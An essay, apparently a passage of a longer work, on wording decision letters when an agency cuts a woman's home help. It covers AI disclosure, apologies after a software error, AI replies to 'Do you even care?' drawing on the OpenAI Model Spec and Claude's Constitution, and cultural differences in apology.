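> I am an artificial intelligence system. I do not have feelings, a body or personal experiences, and I cannot care about you. I have no stake in this decision and will not live with its results. I can make mistakes, and nothing in this letter is legal, medical or financial advice. Any reasons I give may not reflect how I reached my conclusion. Subject to these limitations, I have set your home help at 12 hours a week from 1 July. I bear no responsibility for this decision. Please check important information.

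She has to read five sentences about the software before reaching her own news. The system has no grounds for some of its denials, and the letter doesn't say who is responsible if the software isn't. It also tells her to check the information, but not where.

### A better letter

> About your home help
>
> From 1 July we will pay for 12 hours of home help a week instead of 20. Your evening visits will stop, and you will be alone when you wash and go to bed.
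>
> We pay for evening help only when a person cannot manage alone. Your assessment on 12 May records that you now can.
>
> If that is wrong, call Helen Marsh on 555 0142 by 15 June. She can change the decision, and your visits will continue until she has answered.
>
> We can fit a free fall alarm before the visits end.
>
> Software set your hours and drafted this letter. I checked both against your file.
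>
> David Price, Home Care Manager

Each line has a purpose:

- The heading is the only buffer. It prepares her for the subject without delaying the news.
- "From 1 July we will pay" gives the old and new hours together, and "we" makes clear that the agency is responsible.
- "Your evening visits will stop" begins the acknowledgement of harm. She can check it against her own life, and it tells her what she needs to plan for.
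- The next two sentences give the rule and the fact, which makes this a strong reason in Janssen and Jansen's sense. The agency has to take both from the software's record of the decision.
- "If that is wrong" invites a correction without suggesting that the agency has found a mistake. Helen Marsh did not approve the cut, so she isn't reviewing her own work.
- The promise to continue the visits means that she risks nothing by asking. A person who would lose care during a review has more reason to give up.
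- The fall alarm deals with a danger that the decision creates, and the agency must have one ready to fit.
- The disclosure comes after everything she needs to act on. "I" refers to David Price, and if he hasn't opened her file, the agency has to delete that sentence.

The letter contains no regret. If Price is sorry that her evenings will be harder, he can add a sentence in his own words after the reason, but the software shouldn't add one for him.

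### When the cut was a mistake

Now suppose the software ignored her diabetes and the agency discovers this a few weeks after the visits stopped. Price writes again:

> We made a mistake about your home help, and we apologise.
>
> Our software ignored your diabetes, and I missed the error when I checked. You were entitled to 20 hours a week. Because of our mistake, you have had to wash and get to bed alone since 1 July.
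>
> Your evening visits will start again on Monday. We will also pay back what you spent on help in the meantime.
>
> We have stopped using the software to set hours for people with diabetes, and staff are rechecking every award it made for them.
>
> I would like to visit you this week to hear what else went wrong. Please call me on 555 0187.
>
> David Price, Home Care Manager

Price apologises on the agency's behalf and also admits his own part, because his first letter told her he had checked the file when he hadn't. Blaming only the software would leave that claim uncorrected.

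Price should write this letter himself, though software can collect the facts for him. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested everyday messages, including an apology to a colleague, with and without a note that AI had helped write them. People took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Price's apology is partly meant to show what kind of official he is, so AI help would weaken it more than it would weaken a notice about hours.

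If the woman reports the omission in the agency's chat service, the AI needn't wait for Price before admitting the problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to acknowledge a significant error at once, then correct it or ask how to proceed. The AI could write, "Your assessment doesn't mention your diabetes. I have sent it to David Price for review today." It should not add several lines of self-reproach. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, similarly asks Claude to take ownership of mistakes without "self-flagellation".

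### Other situations

| Situation | Who should speak | What the message should contain | Apology or regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified loss | The organisation, with AI drafting if it wishes | The loss, the true reason and a route to a human | No apology for a wrong; any sympathy comes from a human who has it |
| Wrongful loss | A responsible official | The error, what the organisation will restore and what will change | A full apology from the organisation |
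| Disputed rule | The organisation, with a human available to discuss the rule | How the rule led to the result, who disputes it and how to protect one's position | No apology yet, and no claim that the rule is beyond question |
| AI as messenger only | The AI, naming the human who decided | The decision, that person's reasons and how to reach them | None from the AI |
| Death or comparable loss | A human, in person if possible | The news in plain words, then time and continuing support | The human's own condolences |

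An agency may correctly apply a rule that is in dispute. Suppose a disability charity is asking a court to strike down the rule on evening help. The agency could truthfully tell the woman, "We applied the rule correctly", but she also needs to know about the case and whether she must appeal by 15 June to benefit if the charity wins.

When someone has died, the message should come from a person, even if a machine could word it well. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), chaplains built chatbots and then discussed what the chatbots couldn't do. One chaplain accepted that a chatbot can say it is sorry, but thought there was "more value in it when it comes from another human being". The chaplains described part of their work as carrying someone's concerns with them. An AI can still help the family afterwards with forms and telephone numbers.

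### "Do you even care?"

The woman may put this question to the chat service after reading her letter. A suitable reply would be:

> I don't know whether I feel anything, so I can't honestly tell you that I care as a person would. But what happens to you at night matters to this decision, and your assessment may be missing something. What is bedtime like for you now? If you can't manage safely, I can send your answer to Helen Marsh today. She can change the decision, and you can call her on 555 0142.

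Only one sentence of the reply is about the AI, because she asked, and the rest is about her. If she answers that she has fallen and can't get up, the system should help her reach the emergency services before it discusses anything else.

OpenAI's 2025 rules would have allowed a warmer answer. They let a model say it cares about human well-being if asked directly, but forbade it to pretend to have feelings. "Care" can mean acting for someone's good, so a tutoring program might fairly claim to care about a pupil's progress. The claim is harder to defend for a system that has just cut a woman's home help on behalf of the agency that saves the money. Anthropic's advice fits this case better. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the high bar for expressing feelings in professional settings, and warns that overclaiming feelings could do harm.

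She may really be asking whether anyone at the agency cares. Nothing the AI writes can settle that, but a call from Helen Marsh the next morning would be some evidence that someone does.

### Would better letters make harmful decisions easier to impose?

The evidence partly supports this objection. Janssen and Jansen found that strong reasons made readers more willing to accept a refusal. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock-up of a Dutch police system with 717 people. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation. Locker's advice also shows that a good refusal letter may serve the sender. She wanted customers to feel that they would have done the same in the company's place, and she recommended giving a reason "when it makes the sender's organization look good".

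Unlike Locker's advice, the third norm requires the agency to give the true reason even when it looks bad. If the agency cut evening visits to save money, it should say so in the letter. The woman can then complain to her elected representative about the budget instead of arguing with a nurse about her hip.

A clear letter can still make an unjust rule seem reasonable, and no wording can prevent that. But a cold letter doesn't protect the recipient either. People in Arkansas received notices with little warmth and no usable explanation, and it took lawyers to find out what had gone wrong. A better safeguard is for agency staff to recheck a random sample of cuts after the letters go out, including cuts nobody appealed, and for the agency to publish how many were wrong. If a new letter reduces appeals but the sample contains as many mistakes as before, the letter is discouraging people who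 should object, and the agency should withdraw it.

An agency that won't pay for a reviewer with real authority should not use the wording of the better letter. If Helen Marsh had no real authority, naming her would falsely reassure the woman, much as "I deeply regret this decision" would.

### People who want warmth and don't mind its source

Some people would prefer the emotional letter, and may find it kinder than the plain one even if they know that software wrote it. Experiments on machine sympathy show that AI messages can make people feel heard, and it seems patronising to deny them this comfort for their own good.

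But people differ in the tone they like, and a decision letter goes to everyone. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), some people found the chatbot's attempts at empathy helpful, while others found them forced or artificial. They were trying out a tool for managing stress, whereas the woman can't avoid the agency's letter and needs its facts whatever tone she likes. The agency could offer a separate, optional service for people who want to talk, as long as the agency doesn't use what they say there to decide their hours.

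An AI can also keep much of what people like about warmth without claiming to feel anything. *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply answer that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Both remarks are kind, and neither claims that Claude feels anything. The document rules out even white lies told to be nice, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The same post includes Patrick McKenzie's account of signing off with something like "See you later", to which Claude replied that it would be there when he returned. The reply was still warm, though McKenzie called the exchange "beautifully inhuman".

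Nobody has compared the plain letter with the emotional one on people who have actually lost care. If such a test showed that the plain letter left people more distressed and no better informed, the sixth norm would need a stronger defence.

### Apologies in different cultures

Janssen and Jansen expect similar results in English-speaking countries, but all their participants had a Dutch background. Amare told Jackson that Americans like very direct signs and that she wanted to study how people in other cultures respond.

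Apologies also vary by culture. William Maddux and colleagues compared Japan and the United States in 2011 and found that Japanese people apologised more often, including for things they had not done. They concluded that an apology tends to express general remorse in Japan and to assign blame in the United States. A letter without an apology might therefore seem ruder to a Japanese reader than to an American, who might take an apology as an admission of error.

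German can separate the two meanings of "sorry", with "es tut mir leid" for sympathy and "Entschuldigung" for asking to be excused. Software that translates the woman's letter could therefore turn an expression of sympathy into an admission of fault, or the reverse.

The agency can keep the facts the same in every language and let the courtesies vary. Where readers expect an apology as ordinary politeness, leaving it out would seem insulting, so it is better for the letter to give the reason and then say, in the agency's name, "we are sorry for the difficulty this will cause". Before the agency sends the letters, native speakers who receive home care should read them and explain in their own words what they think has happened and what they could do about it.
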